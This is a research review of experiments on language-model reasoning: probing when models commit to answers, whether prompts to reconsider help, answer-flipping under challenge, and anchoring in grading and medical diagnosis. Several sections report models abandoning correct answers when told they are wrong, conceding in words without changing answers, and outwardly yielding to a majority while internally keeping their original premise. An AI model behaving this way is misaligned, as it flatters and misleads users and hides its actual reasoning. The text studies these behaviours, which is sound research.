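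In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles in which several candidates looked equally likely until the model had worked through the rules. The model solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles after writing out an explanation, but before it had written anything, a probe for the final answer did no better than chance.

The researchers then looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another of the same design to predict its final answer.

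| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate named next | 0.966 | 0.234 |
| The final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, 0.867 against 0.240. The probe could read the final answer only as the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 at four tokens before, 0.857 at one token before, and 0.389 at two tokens after.

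A weak probe could also produce a low score. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.317, so it could have detected a fairly faint signal of that kind. The model may still have represented the answer in a form the probe couldn't detect.

The researchers also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, about as often as without a swap. The researchers treat this test as exploratory, though it suggests that what a model is about to mention can change without affecting its final answer.

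This is a particular problem when testing instructions to consider alternatives, because they make a model name more candidate answers. A probe's prediction could shift from cirrhosis to an ulcer to stomach cancer as the model lists them, and a researcher could mistake these shifts for evidence that the model hasn't settled on an answer.

The puzzle results, however, may not apply to reasoning models in general. Han and colleagues turned off the models' separate reasoning mode, so the explanation was ordinary output. The task also needed several steps, and the model may not yet have had a final answer for the probe to read when it named the wrong candidate. In that case, the probe correctly showed that no decision existed yet.

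The same paper found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, using general-knowledge questions and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At points where the next option named was not the final answer, the probes beat a fixed guess of the most common letter by 0.628 for the final answer and 0.230 for the next option. The final-answer probe still led by 0.402 at points before the model had referred to any option by its letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe gave the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent, so it was tracking the model's choice and not simply the correct answer.

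It isn't clear why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the probe and the points in the trace all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and task separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the puzzles.

The objection therefore weakens some probe results more than others. It is weak against the "New World Order" example, because the prediction of a probe that detected which option came next would have changed as the model went through the list, and this probe's prediction did not. Forced answers also agree with the probes on easy questions. The objection is strongest when a probe succeeds only shortly before the answer appears, or when nobody has checked whether it also predicts the next candidate.

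### Can text after the commitment still be useful?

Checking usually leaves an answer unchanged, but it can still remove a large share of the errors. Suppose a model's first stable answer is right in 95 of 100 traces, and checking corrects two of the five errors. The answer stays the same in the other 98 traces, so a researcher who looked only at forced answers would find almost all the later text redundant.

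Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent. With half the numbers changed, these figures fell to 72 and 27 percent.

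The earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven. Runs with altered late text still contained the correct working, while runs with altered early text had no later text that could repair the errors. Changing half the numbers in the late text also changed 28 percent of the answers, so the model was still using that text. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling it useless, since it may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

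Stopping the reasoning early gives a more direct estimate of how much the later text adds to accuracy. Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent. On recall questions, this saved 68 percent of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 96.7 percent of its accuracy. On science questions, it saved 33 percent of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

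Later reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang and Zhu examined 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with its full trace but right when they stopped it early. In these problems, the trace had first reached the right answer and then replaced it. Ballon and colleagues found that for 7 to 11 percent of the science questions, the answer was right before any reasoning but wrong at the end.

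### When should the instruction come?

None of these researchers gave a model the same instruction to consider alternatives at different points in its trace, so the evidence on timing is indirect. When the answer is fixed before the model writes its first sentence, as with most tool choices, only an instruction in the prompt can affect the model before that point.

A wrong answer seems to get harder to overturn as the trace grows. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had another, usually stronger, model continue them. On the science questions, the second model reached the right answer 43 to 68 percent of the time when given the first fifth of the trace, but only 25 to 50 percent of the time when given the first four-fifths. It also repeated the first model's wrong answer more often when given the longer portion. Part of this decline must come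 from question difficulty, because the questions a model still gets wrong late in its reasoning tend to be harder.

An instruction inserted at a fixed point in the trace would also reach different models at different stages. Halfway through, gemma-4-26B has usually been committed to an answer for some time, while gpt-oss-20b may still be switching between answers. A fair comparison would require placing the instruction relative to each trace's own commitment boundary.

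Prompting a model to consider alternatives earlier isn't necessarily better. In guided reflection, a doctor argues against a diagnosis she has already written down, and the car mechanics who resisted an anchor knew which price to argue against. A model that has not yet settled on an answer can only follow a general request for alternatives. Just after the boundary, the instruction could name the model's answer and ask for evidence against it, but it would then have to get the model to abandon that answer.

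## Does asking a model to reconsider make its answers better?

Asking a model to reconsider sometimes improves its answers. The gains are clearest when the model first answered without reasoning, or when it received new information along with the request. In the most direct trial of an instruction to consider alternatives, a small reasoning model wrote more and used more phrases such as "wait", but was no more accurate.

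### The hopeful case

Language models learn about biases, counterarguments and failed replications from their training text, but an ordinary question tends to bring out the popular answer without them. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, sees this as a reason to question a model's answers. Hills also argues that a model can evaluate its knowledge only once that knowledge is in the text, and therefore recommends getting an answer first and then asking, "Could you be wrong?"

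For example, Hills asked ChatGPT-4o about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options often choose nothing or are less satisfied. The model explained the effect and described evidence for it, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it brought up the controversy over the effect. In another conversation, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that doesn't exist. When he asked the same follow-up question, it pointed out that the disorder seemed to be fictional. Hills ran each of his three conversations more than ten times and got similar responses every time.

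The conversations show that models leave out relevant knowledge, but Hills did not measure accuracy. He also used the prompt only on answers with a known flaw, so his examples illustrate corrections but can't be used to estimate the harm rate. A model that said "Yes, I could be wrong" and listed objections after every answer would do just as well on them.

Hills draws on an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to make a factual estimate, think about why it might be wrong, and estimate again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy far more than it did when people simply estimated again. But combining keeps part of the first estimate, which limits the damage from a bad second estimate. A model can't average two diagnoses, such as cirrhosis and prostate cancer, so it has to keep its first diagnosis or replace it.

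### A direct trial of the instruction

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* tested the instruction on predicting the main product of a chemical reaction, a task with checkable answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three stages. It first learned to imitate reasoning traces from a larger model, Kimi K3. It then trained on its own traces that had reached the right product, and finally learned to prefer its successful traces to its unsuccessful ones.

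After each stage, the researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt. "Commit" told the model to settle on its first well-supported conclusion and not explore alternatives. "Consider alternatives" told it to consider at least two plausible products, check whether any earlier inference could be wrong, and revise if it found a better interpretation. "Think more" told it to work carefully and at length. The model answered each of 5,000 questions eight times under each instruction and eight times with none.

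| Added instruction | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 29.0% | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Commit (change in points) | −1.03 | −0.82 | −0.49 |
| Consider alternatives (change in points) | +0.14 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| Think more (change in points) | −0.90 | −0.26 | −0.42 |

The instruction to consider alternatives did not help at any stage. The loss at stage 2 is statistically significant even after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the other two changes could be due to chance. With 40,000 answers in each condition, the trial would probably have detected a gain of even one point.

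The traces did change. At stage 1, their average length rose from 488 to 516 tokens, and the rate of phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" or "alternatively", more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens.

But 0.66 per 1,000 tokens is only about one phrase in every three traces, although the model had been told to consider at least two products every time. The researchers also extracted the molecules from the traces and found that 8.0 percent of stage 1 traces moved from one candidate structure to another without the instruction, compared with 7.8 percent with it. The model may have discussed some alternatives in words, but it seems to have largely ignored the instruction. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving this model the instruction than about the value of comparing alternatives.

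Training is a likely reason why a sentence in the prompt did not restore Qwen3-8B's habit of using phrases of reconsideration. The model used such phrases in every trace before training, but lost the habit by imitating Kimi K3, which used them in only 11 percent of its traces. Kimi K3 may have used them so rarely because it could see the right product as it wrote, or because the researchers had asked for short traces in a fixed format. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model that reached 79 percent accuracy, but they did not try the instructions on it.

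Another weakness is that the standard prompt already told the model to revise its reasoning if its product seemed implausible. The trial therefore compared a weak request to reconsider with a stronger one. The researchers recorded answers and text but not activations, so they could not see whether the instruction affected an early commitment.

### Telling the model it is wrong

The same researchers also sent a second message after the model had answered. In one version, they neutrally asked it to review its work and keep or change its answer. In another, they told it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Accuracy was lower after the model was told it was wrong than after the neutral review, by 3.7 points at stage 1, 4.1 at stage 2 and 9.2 at stage 3.

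The researchers counted changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so the correction and harm rates are available. These are the figures for stage 3, where 41.6 percent of first answers were right.

| What followed the first answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| "There may be an issue with it" | 3.9% | 11.7% |
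| Told it was wrong | 6.4% | 32.3% |
| Told it was correct | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| The same question again, from a blank start | 17.4% | 25.1% |

When told it was wrong, the model gained 0.584 × 6.4 = 3.7 points by correcting wrong answers and lost 0.416 × 32.3 = 13.4 points by abandoning correct ones, a net loss of 9.7 points from its first answers. By the same calculation, the neutral review lowered its score by about half a point, so the two prompts differ by the reported 9.2 points.

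Having the model start from scratch corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as telling it that it was wrong, and turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. The model could therefore reach many of the right products but did not find them when challenged. Taking the most common of nine answers to each question raised accuracy to 54.0 percent. The model may have responded poorly to criticism partly because the chat format removed its earlier reasoning, leaving only its previous answer and no working to check.

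### Flipping and reconsidering

A model may change its answer because it reconsidered the evidence or only because someone questioned it. To tell which, researchers have to challenge both right and wrong answers and see whether the model responds to them differently.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, tested ten mostly older models by suggesting the right option after a wrong answer and a wrong option after a right one. Their selectivity score is the percentage of wrong answers that a model corrected minus the percentage of right answers that it gave up. GPT-4o corrected 79.9 percent and gave up 8.3 percent, for a score of 71.6. SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, good or bad, and so scored zero. Gemma3-4B scored −14.1 because it accepted bad suggestions more often than good ones.

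A test that counts only the right answers a model gives up doesn't measure whether it corrects its wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (2023) acknowledges that a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on such a test. GPT-4o-mini would have scored nearly as well in the experiment by Nee and colleagues, where it gave up only 3.9 percent of its right answers, but it accepted only 31.6 percent of the corrections.

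A request to consider alternatives gives a model less help than a suggested answer, because the model has to find the arguments itself. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments change a model's answers. Seven models wrote arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions, then answered the questions in new conversations. When a model answered correctly, it saw one of its own arguments for a wrong option, with no claim that the user disagreed, and answered again.

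The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5 percent of its right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3 percent. All seven models gave up more right answers when told that they had written the argument themselves, with an average increase of 7.1 percentage points. Longer arguments made little difference on average. Models gave up 80.8 percent of their right answers about moral disputes but only 20.9 percent in elementary mathematics, perhaps because they could check the mathematics.

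A model told to argue for other answers could end up reading the same kind of text in its own trace. However, the researchers ordered the models to defend a wrong option, so the arguments were more one-sided than a fair comparison would be. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes and didn't test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers. The 17.5 to 97.3 percent range therefore covers only harm rates and can't show whether any of the models were reconsidering.

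### Seeing its own answer makes a model harder to move

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured both kinds of change in Qwen3.5-27B. The model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before each answer, with its separate reasoning mode off. Ni then gave it a note from "another participant" that named a right or wrong option, sometimes with an argument. In some runs, the model saw only the question and the note. In others, it also saw its earlier reasoning and answer, and was asked at the end to keep or change that answer. The figures below are for questions the model got right only some of the time.

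| What the model received | Fresh question | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers corrected** | | |
| No note | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Note naming the right option | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| The same note with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| **Right answers lost** | | |
| No note | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Note naming a wrong option | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| The same note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |

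Showing the model its earlier answer protected right answers from a bare wrong note, but it also prevented most of the corrections that a bare right note would have produced. Attributing the reasoning to another participant gave similar protection, so the effect did not depend on the model seeing the answer as its own.

Arguments could still change the model's answers. When it could see its earlier answer, it accepted 71.4 percent of corrections that came with a true argument and gave up 20.5 percent of right answers when the argument was false. The gap suggests that the model was evaluating the arguments to some extent, though the two rates come from different sets of answers.

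The rows without a note are closest to a plain request to reconsider. When the model saw its earlier answer and was asked to keep or change it, it corrected 8.5 percent of wrong answers and made 2.1 percent of right ones wrong. When it received only the question again, the figures were 21.4 and 5.2 percent. The correction rate was about four times the harm rate in both cases, so reviewing the earlier answer led to fewer changes without improving that ratio. These are small samples from one model. If the result holds more widely, a request to reconsider has to overcome the influence of the model's earlier answer, unlike an instruction in the original prompt.

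The effect of the notes also depended on where they were placed. Without a note, the model almost always answered these questions correctly. A note that only named a wrong option did the most harm just before the model answered, where it caused errors on 21.7 percent of questions, compared with 10.9 percent in the system message before the question. A note that also gave a false argument caused more errors before the question (67.2 percent) than after the answer options (40.4 percent). Ni moved claims rather than instructions, so these results are only a reason to test whether an instruction's position matters too.

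### Does the next attempt repeat the mistake?

A model might recognize that it has made a mistake and still make it again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to find or invent questions with a tempting wrong answer for a psychological test, without copying any from the existing test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

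The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed. The model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent, so the models repaired about 27 percent of their failures. The harm rate was zero by design because the models retried only failed questions, whereas in ordinary use nobody tells a model which answers to leave alone.

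Much of the gain may come from having another try. A plain retry did about as well as a retry with keywords or step-by-step advice, although a written explanation of the failure helped somewhat more. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4 percent of the time. Some errors were so common that 74.7 percent would have matched by chance, so only the difference of about 11 points is evidence that models repeated their particular mistakes.

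In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. Its reasoning mentioned the rule against copying from the test but wrongly concluded that the riddle wasn't on the test. After reflecting, the model justified the same riddle again. Reasoning models benefited no more from reflection than other models did. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Other language models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human judges.

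A model asked to reconsider a factual question may not have a better answer to give. *Not One Belief* followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them. Telling the model the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the wording. In a related test on four models, a retrieved sentence corrected 67 to 76 percent of persistent errors if it contained the answer, but no more than 12 percent if it didn't.

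Models have more ways to check an answer in mathematics, because they can redo the calculation. Even so, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that forced reconsideration raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.0 points on a subset of mathematics problems and lowered that of Llama 3.1-8B by 4.2. Changing the wording of the prompt, for example from telling the model that its reasoning might be wrong to asking it to check each step, had only a modest effect. Accuracy after the prompt was higher when the model had been more uncertain, so asking for reconsideration only on uncertain answers may work better than refining the wording.

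### Room to reason

The strongest evidence for asking again comes from Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026). Lee had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models could write a reply of at most 96 tokens before giving a final answer, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points in the three comparisons that used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

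On general-knowledge questions, the longer limit raised Qwen3-4B's correction rate from 12.3 to 43.2 percent and its harm rate from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. Since 66 percent of its first answers were right, corrections with full replies added 14.7 points to its accuracy and harm removed 9.0. The two would have been equal at an initial accuracy of 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76 percent. The only estimated net loss with full replies was 1.2 points, for OLMo-2 7B on science questions, and it could be due to chance. That model's initial accuracy on those questions was 76.6 percent, above its break-even point of 74.2.

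These results are a good reason not to test reconsideration with very short replies. Nee and colleagues allowed their three local models only four tokens, so they had no room to check a suggestion before accepting it.

But the gains don't show that the challenge itself helped. Lee read each model's first answer before the model had written any reasoning, so the reply to the challenge was its first chance to work through the problem. A neutral request to explain the answer might have produced the same improvement, but Lee did not test one. A reasoning model writes a trace before its first answer, so it would probably gain less from the challenge.

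A model can concede in writing without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80 percent of its full replies on general-knowledge questions with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it gave up only 19.7 percent of its right answers.

### Evidence from current models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. As a control, they replayed each conversation without the line that challenged the model. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Challenges could therefore make one model more accurate and another less accurate, even if both change their answers about equally often.

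The wording of the challenge also mattered. On moral questions, the models most affected by a user stating the opposite opinion were not the ones most affected by a user merely disputing the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 13 points more often after the opinion and 22 points more often after the challenge. Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so these changes can't be counted as corrections or as harm.

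Both kinds of challenge suggest that the user disagrees, which an instruction to consider alternatives doesn't have to do. Nine of the models also ran without visible reasoning. No published trial seems to have given current frontier reasoning models the plain instruction used in the chemistry study and measured both corrections and harm against a control.

### What happens inside the model

Lee comes closest to measuring activations as well as answers. When the model's first answer was right, a probe on activations from just before that answer helped predict whether the model would abandon it when challenged. The probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone in three of four tests, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 AUROC. Some of the vulnerability was therefore present before the user objected.

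Lee also steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers, in a version of the test where it had to respond to the challenge without reasoning. At its most effective, the steering reduced the harm rate from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also reduced the correction rate from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. The steering direction seems to have controlled a general tendency to change answers rather than the ability to tell good changes from bad ones.

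That tendency may matter less when a model can reason. Lee trained a probe to tell which wrong answers a model would correct, and used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on predictions from confidence alone when replies were short, but not when the model had room to finish reasoning. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones seem to have had a common cause in the short replies, while the written reasoning in the longer ones weakened the link between them.

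Weak evidence also suggests that a model's activations carry information about which mistakes it can fix. A probe in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.614, whereas signals from the model's behavior did not predict them. But a probe's scores can also reflect whichever answer the model settles on. In *Not One Belief*, a probe trained to recognize right first answers gave higher scores both when Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer and when it switched to a right one. This pattern was weak or absent in most of the other models.

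None of these experiments tests whether an instruction changes an early commitment, because the challenges came after the model had answered. No one seems to have tested whether an instruction to consider alternatives changes a reasoning model's activations before its first answer.

A changed answer would not prove that the model's early commitment had changed either. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied models that changed their answers to match a unanimous majority of other models. In three of the four models tested, the premise behind the original answer could still be read from the activations after the model had stopped stating it. Adding that premise's direction back into the activations restored the original answer, but only in the Qwen models.

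## Do longer reasoning or more specific instructions reduce anchoring and premature answers?

Longer reasoning has not reliably reduced anchoring in the tests so far, though few of them varied its length much. Some specific instructions reduced anchoring or stopped models from answering too soon. Most of these effects were small, and an instruction that worked on one task often failed on another.

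### How long did the models actually think?

If reasoning helps a model get past a first impression, more of it should weaken an anchor. Kraishan tested this with 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each came in a neutral version and a version with a biasing detail, which in the anchoring problems was an irrelevant number. Models chose from 7 or 11 numbered options, and Kraishan scored the bias as

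s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1).

Here μ_T is the average choice with the biasing detail, μ_C is the average choice without it, and n is the number of options. The sign k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as people's usual bias. If an anchor moves the average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-option scale, s is 0.16, which is about the average anchoring score in this experiment.

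Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models, running each reasoning model with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and with reasoning off where the model allowed it. A limit only sets a maximum, and providers applied the limits differently, so the table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the models used.

| Model | Reasoning off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
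| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same length even when its reasoning limit was eight times higher, so comparing results by limit could not show whether longer reasoning changed its bias. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used.

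No model's bias reliably fell as the model used more tokens. Reasoning models were also no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher (interval from 0.010 lower to 0.074 higher, p = .157). The data don't show that reasoning made bias worse, but they make a large overall improvement unlikely.

The comparison is less informative about anchoring in particular because it combines all six biases. The largest scores came from problems about loss aversion, where models leaned the opposite way from people, perhaps because they were calculating expected values. A change in anchoring alone could easily go unnoticed in this average. Kraishan also tested each bias separately and found no reliable trend, but with only five anchoring problems, a modest trend would have been hard to detect. Anchoring scores ranged from 0.11, for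 a reasoning model, to 0.20, for a model without reasoning.

The range of lengths was also narrow. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much to the limits, and it stayed below about 800 tokens. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any problem, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

### Are reasoning models harder to anchor?

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one on numerical estimates and the other on price negotiations. A third study found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the models to ignore the anchor.

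Medical results are mixed too. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models three times on each of 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. In 24 of the cases, the initial findings were misleading. Two emergency doctors judged the responses to these cases, and the share they found inadequate in diagnosis, next steps or treatment ranged from 6.9 percent for DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.4 percent for GPT-5.1. The share for Grok 4, another reasoning model, was 23.6 percent.

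One of these patients had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke. He also had different blood pressures in his two arms, because the real problem was a tear in the wall of his aorta. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 attributed the difference to a narrowed artery in the arm and kept the stroke diagnosis. The standard drugs for a stroke could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 recognized the danger in two runs but recommended such drugs in the third.

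The comparison between models is weak evidence about anchoring, because the cases had no version without the misleading findings. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also did badly on rare diseases, failing in 28.8 and 33.3 percent of responses, so they may just have been worse at these cases in general. DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 are easier to compare because they share a base model and differ mainly in later training. R1, the reasoning model, failed on 6.9 percent of the misleading cases and V3.1 on 22.2 percent. But V3.1 did worse on every kind of case, and Liu and colleagues don't attribute the difference to reasoning.

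*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) reports a more favorable result for reasoning. It tested seven models, all now old, with simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis and with neutral patients who had the same conditions. The six models without a reasoning mode lost between 7.0 and 39.0 percentage points of accuracy when the patient was biased. The reasoning model, o1-mini, lost only 2.1, falling from 87.2 to 85.1 percent. However, o1-mini was also the most accurate model with neutral patients, so its smaller loss may be due to greater medical skill.

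### Longer traces, fewer questions

A model can write longer reasoning while gathering less information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, 32 models worked through 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds, asking for one test result or piece of history at a time. In the last round, most models wrote longer reasoning traces than in the first, but they asked for an average of 1.8 items, down from 7.5. They obtained about a quarter of the information available in that round.

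When the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, models gave a fully correct one by the last round 34.4 percent of the time. The researchers call the remaining failures anchoring. But in the last round models also had to specify the cancer's genetic subtype, so some of these failures came from missing detail rather than from sticking with the first diagnosis. For the same reason, about half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer earned full credit in the last.

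On a scale that doctors use to grade clinical reasoning, 91 percent of the traces passed the threshold for high quality, although considering alternatives was among their weaker points. Models with better traces also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models), so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes reasoning quality as "decorrelated" from accuracy.

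### Can a prompt restore the checking?

Irrelevant text may also make a model stop reasoning too soon. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. The model gpt-oss-120b then wrote half as many reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 64.0 percent. The researchers read traces from another model, which briefly noted that the plays were irrelevant and moved on.

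The reasoning got shorter mostly after the model found a possible answer. In Qwen3-32B's traces on easier problems, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12 percent and the part after it by 36 percent. This resembles premature closure rather than anchoring, since the Shakespeare text doesn't point to a wrong number.

The researchers tried several prompts that asked for more thorough reasoning. The best was a maximum-effort prompt written for another model, DeepSeek v4. According to their summary, it increased trace length by 10 to 15 percent on average when the distracting text was absent, though Qwen3.5-27B's traces did not grow. The distracting text still shortened traces by about as much as it did without the prompt.

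Accuracy did not consistently rise with trace length. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the request for maximum effort raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 67.8 to 70.5 percent, although its traces became slightly shorter. Traces grew longer for both Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, but accuracy rose from 67.0 to 70.9 percent for Gemma and fell from 64.0 to 61.8 percent for gpt-oss. With 400 problems, chance could account for any one of these changes.

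A more direct intervention was to add "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of a finished trace. When the Shakespeare text stayed in the prompt, this raised Gemma's accuracy only from 67.0 to 68.3 percent. When the researchers removed the text before the model continued from the same trace, accuracy reached 71.8 percent, close to the 72.7 percent it scored without any distraction. Qwen3.5-27B showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The effect of adding the same instruction to the same reasoning can therefore depend on what else is in the prompt.

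Rodionov and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on examples with irrelevant text added. Its traces then stayed nearly as long with distractions as without them. After a long series of unrelated exchanges, they averaged 2,606 tokens, compared with 1,611 before the training. But the longer traces recovered little of the accuracy lost to distractions. Accuracy in this condition rose only from 89.1 to 89.8 percent, while the trained model scored 96.1 percent without distractions.

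### Telling a model what to do with the anchor

On the anchoring problems, Kraishan also tried a short instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five problems, by 0.015 on average (p = .057). The consistency is encouraging, but the effect is small. It is less than a tenth of the original anchoring, or about a seventh of one option on an 11-option scale.

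The result is a little surprising, because one might expect repeating a number to strengthen it as an anchor. Perhaps writing the number out makes the model more likely to notice that it is irrelevant. The instruction also let models without reasoning write something before they answered, which may have helped by itself. No other condition tested this by asking them to write unrelated text of the same length. In DeepSeek-V3, one of those models, anchoring increased slightly.

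An instruction can also tell the model to ignore the anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that grade text written by other models. Before each model scored a text from 0 to 5, the researchers told it that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a low score, which they had drawn at random. Seven of eight models gave lower scores as a result.

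Two remedies were tested on GPT-4.1, using a single text. One required the model to analyze each grading criterion separately before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores and other information about revisions.

| Prompt | Score with no earlier score shown | Score with a low earlier score shown | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analyze each criterion | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
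| Disregard earlier scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning slightly widened the gap between scores with and without an anchor, and analyzing each criterion widened it further. With an anchor, the warning raised the score from 3.817 to 4.043, about halfway to the 4.245 given with neither anchor nor warning. But it also raised the score when there was no anchor, by slightly more.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 judged whether marketing messages followed the rules. Among 219 messages that an earlier model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not it saw the label. This estimate is imprecise, so the label could still have lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

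On another 222 messages, which the earlier model had misclassified, the warning removed only part of the effect. Seeing the wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.6 to 11.3 percent with the standard prompt, and from 29.7 to 22.5 percent with the warning. A label may be easier to set aside than a score, but the numerical test used only one text, so the difference between the tasks could also be due to that text.

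### When the patient has already chosen a diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues tested three prompts on a model talking with patients who favored a wrong diagnosis. The first told the model to look out for bias in what the patient said, the second to "consider all relevant medical aspects" before responding, and the third to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding. The second is close to a general consider-the-alternative instruction. After three exchanges with the patient, the model chose one of four answers.

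| Model | Accuracy with a biased patient | Look for bias | Consider everything relevant | Separate facts from opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |

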